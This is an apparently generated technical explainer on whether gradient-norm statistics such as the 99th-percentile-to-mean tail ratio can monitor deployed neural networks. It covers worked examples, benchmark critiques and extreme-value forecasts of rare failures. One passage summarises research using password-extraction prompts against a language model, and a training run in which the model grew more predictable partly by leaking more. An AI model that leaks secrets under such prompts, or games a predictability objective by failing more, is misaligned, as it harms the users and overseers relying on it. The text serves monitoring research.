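# Gradient-distribution statistics, such as tail ratios, as reliability signals for deployed neural networks

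## Gradients, their summary statistics and three meanings of reliability

A gradient-distribution statistic is a number that summarises how strongly each input in a set would change a neural network if it trained on that input. Engineers mostly look at gradients during training. A few papers propose also computing them on the inputs a deployed network receives, to check whether its outputs can still be trusted. One candidate statistic is the tail ratio, the 99th percentile of a set of gradient sizes divided by their mean.

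Operators want such a check because the correct labels for a deployed network's inputs often arrive late or never. As those inputs drift away from the training data, the network's accuracy falls, often without anyone noticing. Operators therefore monitor other signals. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources on this practice. The signals it lists include input features, predictions, embeddings, user activity and system telemetry, but not gradients. Evidence for the established approaches is also thin. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

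### From a photograph to a gradient norm

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Its earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers called features, here just two, with values 3 and 4. The final classification layer has one weight for each pair of class and feature, six in all. To score a class, it multiplies each feature by that class's weight for the feature and adds the results. If the weights are 0.65 and 0 for cat, 0.23 and 0 for dog, and 0 and 0 for fox, the scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0.

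The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The three exponentials here are about 7, 2 and 1, so the softmax output is 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox.

A loss measures how far this output is from a target, which in training is the true label. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. The loss is 0.36 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.30 if it shows a fox.

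The parameter gradient is a list with one slope per weight, each slope being the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training nudges the weights in the opposite direction. In the final layer the slope has a simple form:

slope = (probability of the class − target for the class) × feature

The target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. When the photograph shows a cat, the differences are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and multiplying each by 3 and by 4 gives six slopes: −0.9, −1.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The per-sample gradient norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.87.

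| True label | Loss | Per-sample gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.36 | 1.87 |
| Dog | 1.61 | 5.34 |
| Fox | 2.30 | 5.79 |

The photograph and output are the same in every row, but the label differs, and the norm triples when the favoured class is wrong. In production the label is missing, and the choice of target to replace it changes what the norm measures. Papers also define the gradient's length differently. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) uses the sum of the absolute slopes, which would be 4.2 for the cat.

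### Quantities that are easy to confuse with it

The "gradient norm" on a training dashboard is usually the norm of a batch's average gradient, tracked across training steps. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists its mean, standard deviation and maximum over steps among the standard diagnostics. Per-sample gradients can cancel when averaged. For example, if ten photographs have the features above and seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a fox, their per-sample gradient norms average about 3, but their average gradient is zero because the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies.

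Some monitoring methods build on this property. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) uses the fact that the average gradient over the training data is zero at an interior optimum of the likelihood, and treats a departure of the mean gradient from its reference value as a sign that the data have changed. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, likewise average the gradient over a whole test set before taking its norm. Both methods are closely related to the tail ratio, but neither keeps the spread across inputs, which is all the tail ratio uses.

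Percentiles can also be computed across the coordinates of a gradient, which are the six slopes in the example. *OVIG* (2026), a method for verifying the integrity of a training run, summarises the discrepancy between two gradients with such a percentile profile. A 99th percentile of this kind describes unusual weights and gives no information about unusual inputs.

The gradient with respect to the input measures how the loss changes when the photograph changes and the weights stay fixed. If the two features are treated as the input, raising the second from 4 to 40 does not change the scores, the loss or the input gradient (of length 0.15), because that feature has zero weight for every class. The norm of the parameter gradient, however, rises from 1.87 to 15. A statistic that works for one of these gradients may therefore fail for the other, which matters here because the papers that use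 the name "tail ratio" compute it from input sensitivities.

### The tail ratio and its short history

Here, the tail ratio is the 99th percentile of a set of per-sample gradient norms divided by their mean. It is appealing because it is a single number, needs no second model for comparison, and responds to a small minority of inputs. Suppose a window (a batch of consecutive production inputs) contains 1,000 photographs, of which 980 have a gradient norm of 1.87 and 20 have a norm of 5.79. Those 20 raise the mean by 4%, which an operator would probably dismiss as noise, but they raise the tail ratio from 1 to about 3. If a brittle network is one that behaves smoothly on most inputs and erratically on a few, a tail statistic seems like the right measure.

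In *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, Martnishn and Anderson (2026) computed the ratio from input gradients to study ChainzRule, an architecture with polynomial activations and a training penalty on each layer's sensitivity. On MNIST handwritten digits, the ratio ranged from about 7 to 36 across 32 combinations of network size, activation and regulariser.

Sentivity AI, the company that uses the architecture, released a second preprint eight days later. In *ChainzRule*, Martinsh (2026), apparently the first preprint's lead author under another spelling, called the ratio a "deployment-time proxy for model reliability" and reported that the company monitors it in production. On Pima Diabetes, a set of 768 patient records, ChainzRule had ratios of 1.01 to 1.02, while conventional networks had ratios of 1.07 to 1.09. The preprint infers from such gaps that a low ratio means fewer false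 positives on novel inputs, but it reports no measurements of false positives at high or low ratios and no case in which the ratio raised an alarm before a failure.

The later papers are more careful. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks Achieve Competitive Accuracy and Gradient Stability* (Martnishn, 2026) computes the ratio without labels, using norms of the Jacobian, the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Martnishn acknowledges that nobody has established how the ratio relates to generalisation error across architectures, and leaves "deployment-time reliability certificates" to future work. The validation split for the diabetes figures holds about 77 patients, so the 99th percentile there is practically the largest value. *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) then tests the training penalty in 960 runs, where average accuracy was 76.70% with the penalty and 76.27% with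 no regulariser. This comparison evaluates the penalty as a training method, so it doesn't show whether the ratio works as an alarm.

No published study appears to have tested the tail ratio of parameter gradients as a deployment monitor. One company says it uses the tail ratio of input gradients this way, but that version also has no published test against errors in production.

### Three claims about reliability

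"The ratio indicates reliability" can mean that it ranks trained models by generalisation, that it tracks one model's accuracy as the data become corrupted, or that it flags individual unreliable outputs. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

Testing whether the ratio can rank models requires many trained networks, each with a ratio and an accuracy on unseen data from the same source. In a rough check using Martnishn and Anderson's MNIST table, a higher ratio goes with *higher* test accuracy across the 32 configurations, with a rank correlation of about +0.84. Network size explains part of this, since larger networks had both higher ratios and higher accuracy. Yet the correlation is still about +0.88 among the eight largest networks alone, while it is close to zero among the eight smallest. MNIST is an easy task on which all the accuracies lie between 94.7% and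 98%, so the finding may not hold for other tasks. It still counts against using the ratio as a warning sign, because it rules out reading a low ratio as the mark of a better model.

Testing whether the ratio tracks accuracy requires the opposite design, in which researchers keep the network fixed, change the data, and check whether the ratio moves as accuracy falls. Martnishn and Anderson tested corrupted images, on which ChainzRule averaged 63.84% accuracy against 61.52% for a conventional classification head. This compares two networks on the same images. To support the tracking claim, the results would have to show each network's ratio moving with its accuracy from one corruption to the next, but they give only accuracy for each corruption type.

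A ratio computed over a window of inputs cannot flag individual outputs, even in principle, because all the outputs in the window, correct and incorrect, share the same ratio. Shrinking the window to a single input does not help, since the 99th percentile then equals the mean and the ratio is always 1. Holding back one doubtful answer requires a score for that answer, and the per-sample gradient norm can serve as one. Huang and colleagues compute a norm for each image and use a threshold to decide whether to reject the image as novel. But whether an image is novel is a separate question from whether the network classifies it wrongly, since a network can misclassify an ordinary picture of a cat.

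### Measures and benchmarks

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other explains. Xie and colleagues report both, between a gradient score and accuracy across many test sets. A high R-squared is the stronger result, but someone must still fit the line on shifted data with known labels to turn a score into an accuracy figure. A high rank correlation alone would let an operator say that this week looks worse than last week, but not by how much.

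A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. Neither metric accounts for how common novel inputs are, which matters a great deal in deployment. If one input in 1,000 is novel, the FPR95 threshold rejects about 50 familiar inputs for every novel input it could catch.

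These measures also depend on the level at which researchers apply them. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) gives an example from grokking, the sudden late onset of generalisation during training. Across 22 whole training runs, the total size of the parameters separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.98, while the paper's spectral signal scored 0.41, worse than chance. Within runs, the spectral signal was the useful one for locating fragile stretches of training. Neither quantity is a gradient norm, but the same caution applies to any statistic that someone validates on models and then applies to windows.

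Tests of the tracking claim mostly use two image collections. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five severities, giving 75 versions with known labels. The paper defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, not accuracy under the worst possible one. Its summary score, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scores 76.7%, so its errors on corrupted images average about three quarters of AlexNet's.

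CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, and has 19 corruptions according to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023). It takes little compute to run, which explains much of its popularity. An early version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that results on images this small do not predict robustness on larger ones. The survey adds that neither collection covers all real-world variation. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the corruption often hides the object, so an alarm there may reflect an unreadable image more than an unreliable network.

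Each benchmark version also applies one corruption at one severity to every image, whereas a production fault may affect only a few inputs, such as those from one dirty camera among fifty. The tail ratio is potentially most useful in that case, and testing it would require mixing clean and corrupted images in the same window.

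## What the ratio of the 99th percentile to the mean measures

One dirty camera among fifty supplies 2% of the images in a window. If dirty images produce much larger gradients than clean ones, the 99th percentile falls among the dirty images while the mean stays fairly close to the clean level, so the tail ratio is high. As more cameras get dirty, the mean rises and the ratio falls. A high ratio therefore indicates a fault that affects a small share of the images, while a low ratio can mean either that no cameras are dirty or that nearly all of them are.

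### A lower bound on the share of the top 1%

At least 1% of inputs have a norm at or above the 99th percentile. If the tail ratio is R, each of those norms is at least R times the mean, so the top 1% of inputs hold at least R% of the sum of all norms. The highest ratio in Martnishn and Anderson's MNIST table is 35.6, which means that 1% of the images account for at least 35.6% of the total. No group can hold more than 100% of a total, so the ratio can never exceed 100. (This is a case of Markov's inequality, by which at most 1/c of a set of non-negative numbers can be c or more times their mean.)

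The ratio sets only a lower bound on the share of the total held by the top 1% of values. If the ratio is 5, the top 1% hold at least 5% of the total, but they may hold 90%.

Multiplying every norm by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, because the percentile and the mean grow together. This allows comparisons between architectures whose gradients differ in size, but it is a serious weakness for monitoring one network, since a fault that triples every gradient doesn't change the ratio. This invariance also undercuts Martinsh's interpretation of the diabetes results, that a network with a ratio of 1.01 is less sensitive to small changes in its input than one with a ratio of 1.09, because a network could be a hundred times as sensitive on every input and still have a ratio of 1.01.

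A fault that adds the same amount to every norm lowers the ratio. In the earlier example, 2% of photographs had a norm of 5.79 and the rest had 1.87, for a ratio of 2.97. Adding 10 to each norm makes every photograph's gradient much larger but lowers the ratio to 1.32.

### The ratio as a fault spreads

Suppose 200 cameras send equal numbers of images to a classifier. Clean images have a gradient norm of 0.001, because the network classifies them correctly with high confidence, and dirty ones have a norm of 1. The table also includes two other measures of spread. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all norms are equal and approaches 1 when a few inputs account for nearly all of the total.

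| Dirty cameras | Share of images | Mean norm | Tail ratio | Coefficient of variation | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.17 | 11.8 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.021 | 48 | 6.7 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 20% | 0.20 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one dirty camera, the 99th percentile still comes from a clean image. The dirty images raise only the mean, so the ratio drops to 0.17, lower than when every camera was clean. Once more than 1% of the images are dirty, the percentile jumps to 1 and the ratio goes from 0.09 to 91. After that, the ratio is 1 divided by the mean, or roughly 1 divided by the share of dirty images, so it falls as the fault spreads. An alarm with a threshold of 10 would go off with four dirty cameras but not with forty.

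The swings are large because 0.001 and 1 are so far apart, but the same pattern appears when the norms are closer. With norms of 1.87 and 5.79, the ratio is 0.99 when 0.5% of images are dirty, 2.97 at 2%, 2.18 at 20% and 1.51 at 50%.

Martnishn writes that a ratio near 1 indicates that no small subset of inputs produces disproportionately large gradients. The ratio of 0.99 is a counterexample, since one image in 200 in that example has three times the gradient norm of the others. The problem can't be seen in the diabetes data, because 1% of 77 patients is less than one patient.

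The same arithmetic may explain why, on MNIST, more accurate networks had higher ratios. If Martnishn and Anderson computed the gradients from the loss on the true labels, misclassified digits would have large gradients and confidently recognised ones would have gradients near zero. The ratio should then be somewhat below 1 divided by the error rate. For their four conventional networks without a regulariser, the error rate falls from 3.67% to 2.03% as the networks grow, and the ratio rises from 17.8 to 35.6. At all four sizes, the ratio is 65% to 73% of 1 divided by the error rate. The largest network's 95th percentile is only 0.17 and its 99th is 3.63, which is also what one would expect if about 2% of the images formed a separate group.

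The ratio doubled from the smallest network to the largest mostly because the typical image had a smaller gradient. The mean fell by 40%, which accounts for about three quarters of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. The 99th percentile also rose by 21% and the maximum by 58%, so Martnishn and Anderson are partly right to describe the doubling as growing gradient volatility.

### Heavier tails can lower the ratio

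Real gradient norms rarely form two distinct groups, so smooth distributions are also worth checking. For an exponential distribution, the ratio is ln(100), or about 4.6, whatever its mean.

A lognormal distribution is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of that curve, the 99th percentile is exp(2.326s) times the median and the mean is exp(s²/2) times the median, which gives

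tail ratio = exp(2.326s − s²/2)

The first term dominates when s is small and the second when s is large. The ratio peaks at about 15 when s is 2.33 and falls below 1 once s exceeds 4.65.

In a Pareto distribution, the share of values above x falls as x to the power −a, so a smaller index a means a heavier tail. For a above 1,

tail ratio = 100^(1/a) × (a − 1)/a

For a Pareto distribution with tail index a, the ratio of the 99th percentile to the mean peaks near 8 when a is 1.28. As a approaches 1 from above, the mean grows without limit but the 99th percentile does not, so the ratio goes to zero.

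| Distribution | Tail ratio | Share of the total held by the top 1% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6% | 0.50 |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 6.2 | 9% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, s = 2.33 | 15.0 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Lognormal, s = 3.65 | 6.2 | 91% | 0.99 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 3.1 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Pareto, a = 1.28 | 8.0 | 37% | 0.64 |
| Pareto, a = 1.05 | 3.8 | 80% | 0.91 |

Two lognormal distributions can both have a ratio of 6.2 even though the largest 1% of values make up 9% of the total in one and 91% in the other. An operator who sees 6.2 cannot tell which one the network is producing. The ratio is also misleading for comparing families of distributions. A Pareto distribution with index 3 has a lower ratio than an exponential distribution even though its tail is heavier, meaning that very large values are eventually far more common.

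No lognormal or Pareto distribution can reach the ratio of 35.6 found on MNIST. This is further evidence that a small, separate group of images produced it.

The ratio is also insensitive to changes within the top 1%, except through the mean. If the largest 0.1% of a set of exponential norms all become 100 times larger, the 99th percentile doesn't change, the mean rises by 78%, and the ratio falls from 4.6 to 2.6. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026), which studies stochastic gradient descent under heavy-tailed noise, reports a tail this extreme, with the gradient norms at or above the 99.9th percentile accounting for 99.6% of the sum of squared norms. In a milder case from Martnishn and Anderson's table, the derivative penalty lowered the ratio from 29.1 to 18.4 among polynomial networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, but the largest gradient rose from 12.5 to 19.7.

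### Sampling error in a window

A monitor computes the ratio from a finite window of inputs, few of which carry information about the 99th percentile. A window of 100 inputs has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing nothing above the true 99th percentile. For the roughly 77 patients in Martnishn's validation split, the chance is 46%. It falls below 5% at about 300 inputs.

In small windows, the ratio can depend heavily on how the percentile is defined. Suppose a window of 100 images contains one dirty image of norm 1 and 99 clean ones of norm 0.001. One standard convention takes the 99th value in order, which is clean, and gives a ratio of 0.09. Two others interpolate between the 99th and 100th values. One goes 1% of the way and gives 1.0, and the other goes 99% of the way and gives 90. Two monitoring tools could therefore report ratios that differ by a factor of about 1,000 for the same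 images.

For larger windows, the standard error of the 99th percentile is approximately

√(0.01 × 0.99 / n) ÷ (density of the norms at the percentile)

where n is the number of inputs and the density measures how tightly the norms cluster there. With exponential norms, this works out at 7% of the percentile for 1,000 inputs and 2% for 10,000. The ratio itself has a slightly smaller error, about 6% for 1,000 inputs, because a window that happens to contain several extreme inputs has both a higher percentile and a higher mean. Heavier tails are sparser at the percentile and so harder to measure. For a Pareto distribution with index 2, the percentile's error at 1,000 inputs is 16%.

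These formulas assume a smooth distribution. The estimate gets much worse when a separate group makes up close to 1% of inputs. If exactly 1% of images are dirty, a window of 1,000 contains 11 or more dirty images about 42% of the time, and the ratio is then between about 50 and 83 in nearly all such windows. In the remaining windows, the 99th percentile comes from a clean image and the ratio is usually between 0.09 and 0.2. The ratio would jump between these two levels from one window to the next even if the cameras did not change.

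### Averaging over batches

Computing one gradient per batch takes less computation than computing one per input, but taking the ratio over batches removes most of the tail. With four of the 200 cameras dirty, the ratio over individual images is 48. Averaging the norms within batches of 32 before taking the ratio lowers it to 4.5, because even an unusually bad batch contains only about three dirty images. With batches of 256, the ratio is 2.1. For exponentially distributed norms, batches of 32 lower the ratio from 4.6 to 1.5.

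The gradient norms on training dashboards can have few extreme values, partly because opposing gradients cancel. *ZClip* (2025), a method for suppressing gradient spikes while training language models, relies on this regularity. It flags a training step when the gradient norm is too many standard deviations from the recent mean. In a window of 135 steps early in training, statistical tests rejected a normal distribution, although the central part of the distribution was close to normal. Later in training, the norms became tighter and more symmetric. For a normal distribution, the tail ratio is 1 plus 2.326 times the coefficient of variation, so it adds nothing to the mean and standard deviation that dashboards already record. A near-normal distribution of these norms is not evidence that the per-sample gradient norms behind them lack a heavy tail.

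### Other summaries of the same norms

The mean is the only statistic in the camera table that keeps rising as the number of dirty cameras goes from 0 to 200. The tail ratio, the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient all return to their starting values when every camera is dirty, as must any statistic that is unaffected by the overall scale of the norms. But the mean responds little to a small group with moderately large gradients. In the photograph example, it rose by only 4%.

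The dirty images have little effect on the median until they make up half the window. The median is therefore poor at detecting a few bad cameras but good at detecting a change that affects most inputs, such as new software on every camera. Comparing the mean with the median helps to distinguish these cases. If both double, the whole distribution has probably shifted, and if only the mean doubles, a minority of inputs is responsible.

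*The Order Is The Message* lists the coefficient of variation among the standard diagnostics for gradient norms during training. It responded more strongly to a single dirty camera than any other scale-free measure, rising from 0 to 11.8, because squaring gives the largest norms so much weight. This weighting also makes it unstable. If norms were distributed as in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, its value in a window of 1,000 would depend almost entirely on the one or two largest. For a Pareto distribution with an index of 2 or less, the true standard deviation is infinite, so the estimate does not converge however large the window.

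Unlike the tail ratio, the Gini coefficient rises steadily as the tail gets heavier within both the lognormal and the Pareto family. But it measures inequality across all inputs, so a distribution with a lighter tail can have a higher coefficient. An exponential distribution, whose tail is fairly light, has a coefficient of 0.50, while a Pareto distribution with index 3, whose tail is heavier, has 0.20.

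The most direct measure of a tail is its index, the exponent a of the Pareto distribution. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest norms to the (k+1)th largest, then takes the reciprocal. Its relative error is roughly 1/√k, or 32% for the top 10 norms and 10% for the top 100. A larger k reduces this error but includes norms from the body of the distribution, where the Pareto form may not hold. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the general constraint that tail estimators use an effective sample much smaller than the full one.

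Researchers who study gradient noise during training have dealt with this in different ways. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), which concerns a reinforcement-learning algorithm, calls estimating the index from finite samples "notoriously challenging" and measures kurtosis instead. Kurtosis is an average of fourth powers, so it depends even more on extremes than the standard deviation does. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applies four methods, including a plot of the Hill estimate for many values of k, because no single tail estimator is perfect. The Hill estimator fails on the camera example. When the k + 1 largest norms all come from dirty images and equal 1, every logarithm is zero and the estimated index is infinite, which suggests the lightest possible tail.

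Recording several quantiles avoids most of these problems. The 99.9th percentile easily distinguishes the two lognormal distributions with the same tail ratio of 6.2, since it is 13 times the mean in one and 101 times the mean in the other. If an operator also keeps the quantiles in their original units and compares them with those from a period when the network worked well, a uniform threefold rise becomes obvious. Higher quantiles need more data, however. A window of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing nothing above the true 99.9th percentile, and that quantile requires ten times as many inputs as the 99th for comparable coverage.

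### From the visible tail to rarer failures

Even a full set of quantiles ends at the largest norm in the window, and the window probably doesn't include the worst input the network will ever receive. If each input independently has probability p of exceeding some level, the chance that at least one of n inputs exceeds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this formula for the worst of n unseen queries. A one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of appearing among a million queries, but only a 0.1% chance in a test set of a thousand.

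Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to estimate such failures without observing them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to continuous scores that measure how close a language model comes to a failure on each test query. Let S(t) be the share of queries that score above t. Their method assumes that in the upper tail

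ln S(t) ≈ at + b

so that the scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For example, if the one-in-a-thousand query scores 6 and each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2, the one-in-a-million query should score about 12. A tail ratio could not support such a forecast, because a line needs at least two points and the ratio contains one quantile.

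Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine when the forecast can be trusted. It requires the line to stay straight out to the rarity that matters, and it requires the test set to include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. They split the resulting error into parts:

- The rank term is noise from fitting a line to a few points. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from scale. With ten points it tends to make the forecast too high, because the top test scores are on average rarer than the standard formula assumes.
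- The curvature term depends on the tail's shape. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the forecast is too high, and if it is heavier, the forecast is too low.
- The occupancy term appears when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set happened to miss. The line then describes only the common inputs, and the forecast may be far too low.

The last of these corresponds to a test window in which every camera was clean. Better statistics cannot fix it, because scores on clean images may contain no information about scores on dirty ones. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that close agreement between test and deployment data gives no protection. In their construction, the two distributions are identical except that about two in every N deployment inputs come from a group with much higher scores. As N grows, standard measures of the difference between the distributions shrink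 to zero, but the gap between their one-in-N scores can be arbitrarily large.

The forecast was often wrong on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, they fitted the line on 250 prompts and forecast the probability for the worst of 2,050 others. That forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

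The direction of the error can also change with the size of the test set. For a closely related score on a larger WildChat sample, forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the test set were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of their scores have an upper limit, so that the tail flattens while the line keeps rising, but varying the test set's size did not confirm this. Gradient norms in a final classification layer do have an upper limit for any given features. In the photograph example, the features have length 5 and the differences between probabilities and target can have length at most √2, so no label could give a norm above 7.07, but a straight line extended far enough would predict one.

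Nobody appears to have tried this kind of extrapolation on per-sample gradient norms. Jones and colleagues define their scores so that a higher score is closer to a failure. Gradient norms are not defined that way, so a forecast of the largest norm in the next million inputs would be useful only if large norms had already been shown to accompany errors.

Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. To do this, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. One experiment used a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and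 made leaks much less likely. A version that changed the model as little as possible still reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

Training needed a safeguard to block updates that would raise a risk score. In a run without it, with the split held fixed, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The model became more predictable partly because it failed more often. Training a network to have a low tail ratio would carry the same danger, because a network with equally large gradients on every input has a ratio of exactly 1.

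## Computing gradients when the true label is unknown

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing true label. With one common substitute, a confident output has a smaller gradient than an uncertain one, but with another it has a larger gradient.

### Splitting the last-layer gradient into two factors

Let z_k be the network's score for class k, p_k its softmax probability and h_i the value of feature i. The target gives each class a number t_k, and these numbers add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is then

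loss = −Σ t_k ln p_k = ln(Σ e^(z_k)) − Σ t_k z_k

The two forms are equal because ln p_k is z_k minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. As z_k rises, the first term of the second form rises at the rate p_k and the second term falls at the rate t_k, so the slope for z_k is p_k − t_k. A small increase in the weight between feature i and class k raises z_k by h_i times that increase, so the slope for the weight is (p_k − t_k) × h_i, the formula used for the photograph.

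The slopes therefore form a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature, in which every entry is a row number times a column number. Such a table is called an outer product. Squaring all the entries and adding them up gives Σ(p_k − t_k)² × Σh_i², so

last-layer gradient norm = length of (p − t) × length of h

The first factor is the output term and the second is the feature size. For the photograph of a cat, they are 0.374 and 5, so the norm is 1.87. The sum of absolute slopes, known as the L1 norm, is also a product of an output term and a feature size (0.6 × 7 = 4.2). The target affects only the output term.

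### What each target measures

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) shows that the L1 output term for any single label is 2 × (1 − the label's probability), because the labelled class contributes 1 minus its probability and the probabilities of the other classes add up to the same amount.

Suppose two inputs have equal features, and a network with C = 3 classes outputs class probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for one and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for the other.

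| Target | L1 output term | Confident output | Uncertain output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 2(1 − p of the true class) | 0.04 if right, 1.98 if wrong | 1.20, 1.30 or 1.50 |
| Predicted label | 2(1 − largest p) | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| Uniform distribution | Σ\|p_k − 1/C\| | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| Label sampled from the model (average) | 2Σp_k(1 − p_k) | 0.08 | 1.31 |
| Mix of predicted and random labels (average) | 2(1 − largest p) if that p is above 0.5, otherwise 2(1 − 1/C) | 0.04 | 1.33 |

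The predicted label is the simplest substitute for the true label. The output term of the gradient's L1 norm then depends only on the network's confidence, so the norm ranks inputs with equally large features exactly as confidence does. Any advantage over confidence, which takes the least compute of any baseline score, must come from differences in feature size.

A uniform target gives every class the same value, here one third. The output term then measures how far the output is from uniform, so the confident input has the larger gradient. Huang and colleagues point out that the uniform-target gradient equals the average of the gradients for all the labels.

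Sampling a label from the model's own probabilities imitates the true labels of a perfectly calibrated network, one that is right on 98% of the outputs to which it gives 98% confidence. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) warns against confusing sampled labels with observed ones, because the two produce different matrices when researchers use gradients to approximate a model's curvature. The distinction matters for monitoring because sampled labels contain no information about whether the network is calibrated.

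Sampling also creates its own tail. If every output in a window is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), about 2% of the sampled labels will be unlikely ones with an output term of 1.98. The tail ratio would be about 25 even if the network had made no mistakes. Igoe and colleagues avoid this by averaging the norm over all possible labels, which gives 0.08 for each of these inputs and a ratio of 1.

Averaging the gradients over the possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities, before taking the norm gives exactly zero for every input. Igoe and colleagues nevertheless include the squared norm of that average among their scores and report AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.74 for detecting novel inputs. The formula as written cannot produce this result, which may come from rounding error or from code that also differentiated the probabilities used as weights.

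Xie and colleagues use the mixed target to estimate accuracy on a whole test set. They keep the predicted label when its probability is above 0.5 and otherwise draw a label uniformly at random from all classes. They reason that a label with a probability below 0.5 is more likely to be wrong than right. This assumes that the model is reasonably well calibrated and that its mistakes fall mostly on low-confidence inputs.

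For a single low-confidence input, the random label produces a large gradient. The L1 norm of its output term averages 2(1 − 1/C), whatever the predicted probabilities are. But Xie and colleagues average gradients across the test set before taking the norm. In a large test set, random labels average out to a uniform target, so an input with the output (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) contributes about as much as it would with a uniform target, which is little. A per-sample tail ratio with the mixed target would therefore measure something quite different from their score, and their results do not apply to it.

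The target also determines which end of the distribution contains the unusual inputs. Suppose 98% of the inputs in a window produce the confident output and 2% produce the uncertain one. The tail ratio is 19 with the predicted label but 1.02 with a uniform target, because the uniform target gives the uncertain inputs the smallest norms and the 99th percentile comes from a confident input. A monitor that uses a uniform target would need to track a low percentile instead.

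### Confident errors

If the network is wrong about the confident input, the output term for the true label is 1.98, but with the predicted label it is still 0.04. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, prove the general result behind this example. They wanted to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next, and they used the predicted label to estimate how much each example would change the model. For any label y, the squared length of p − t is

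Σp_k² + 1 − 2p_y

Only the last part depends on the label, and the total is smallest when y is the most probable class, so the predicted label gives the smallest last-layer gradient norm. Ash and colleagues treat this norm as a conservative estimate of an example's influence, which is reasonable for choosing which examples to label. It is a serious limitation for monitoring, because the estimate is furthest below the true value when the network is confident and wrong.

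Without a true label, every output term in the table depends only on the network's probabilities, apart from the randomness in sampled labels. Changing the target therefore does not help the output term distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one with the same probabilities. Both have the same output term, or the same distribution of output terms if labels are sampled. For example, suppose 2% of the inputs in a window are confident errors and the rest are confident and correct. The tail ratio is 25 with true labels, but if the features are equal in size, it is exactly 1 with the predicted label or a uniform target.

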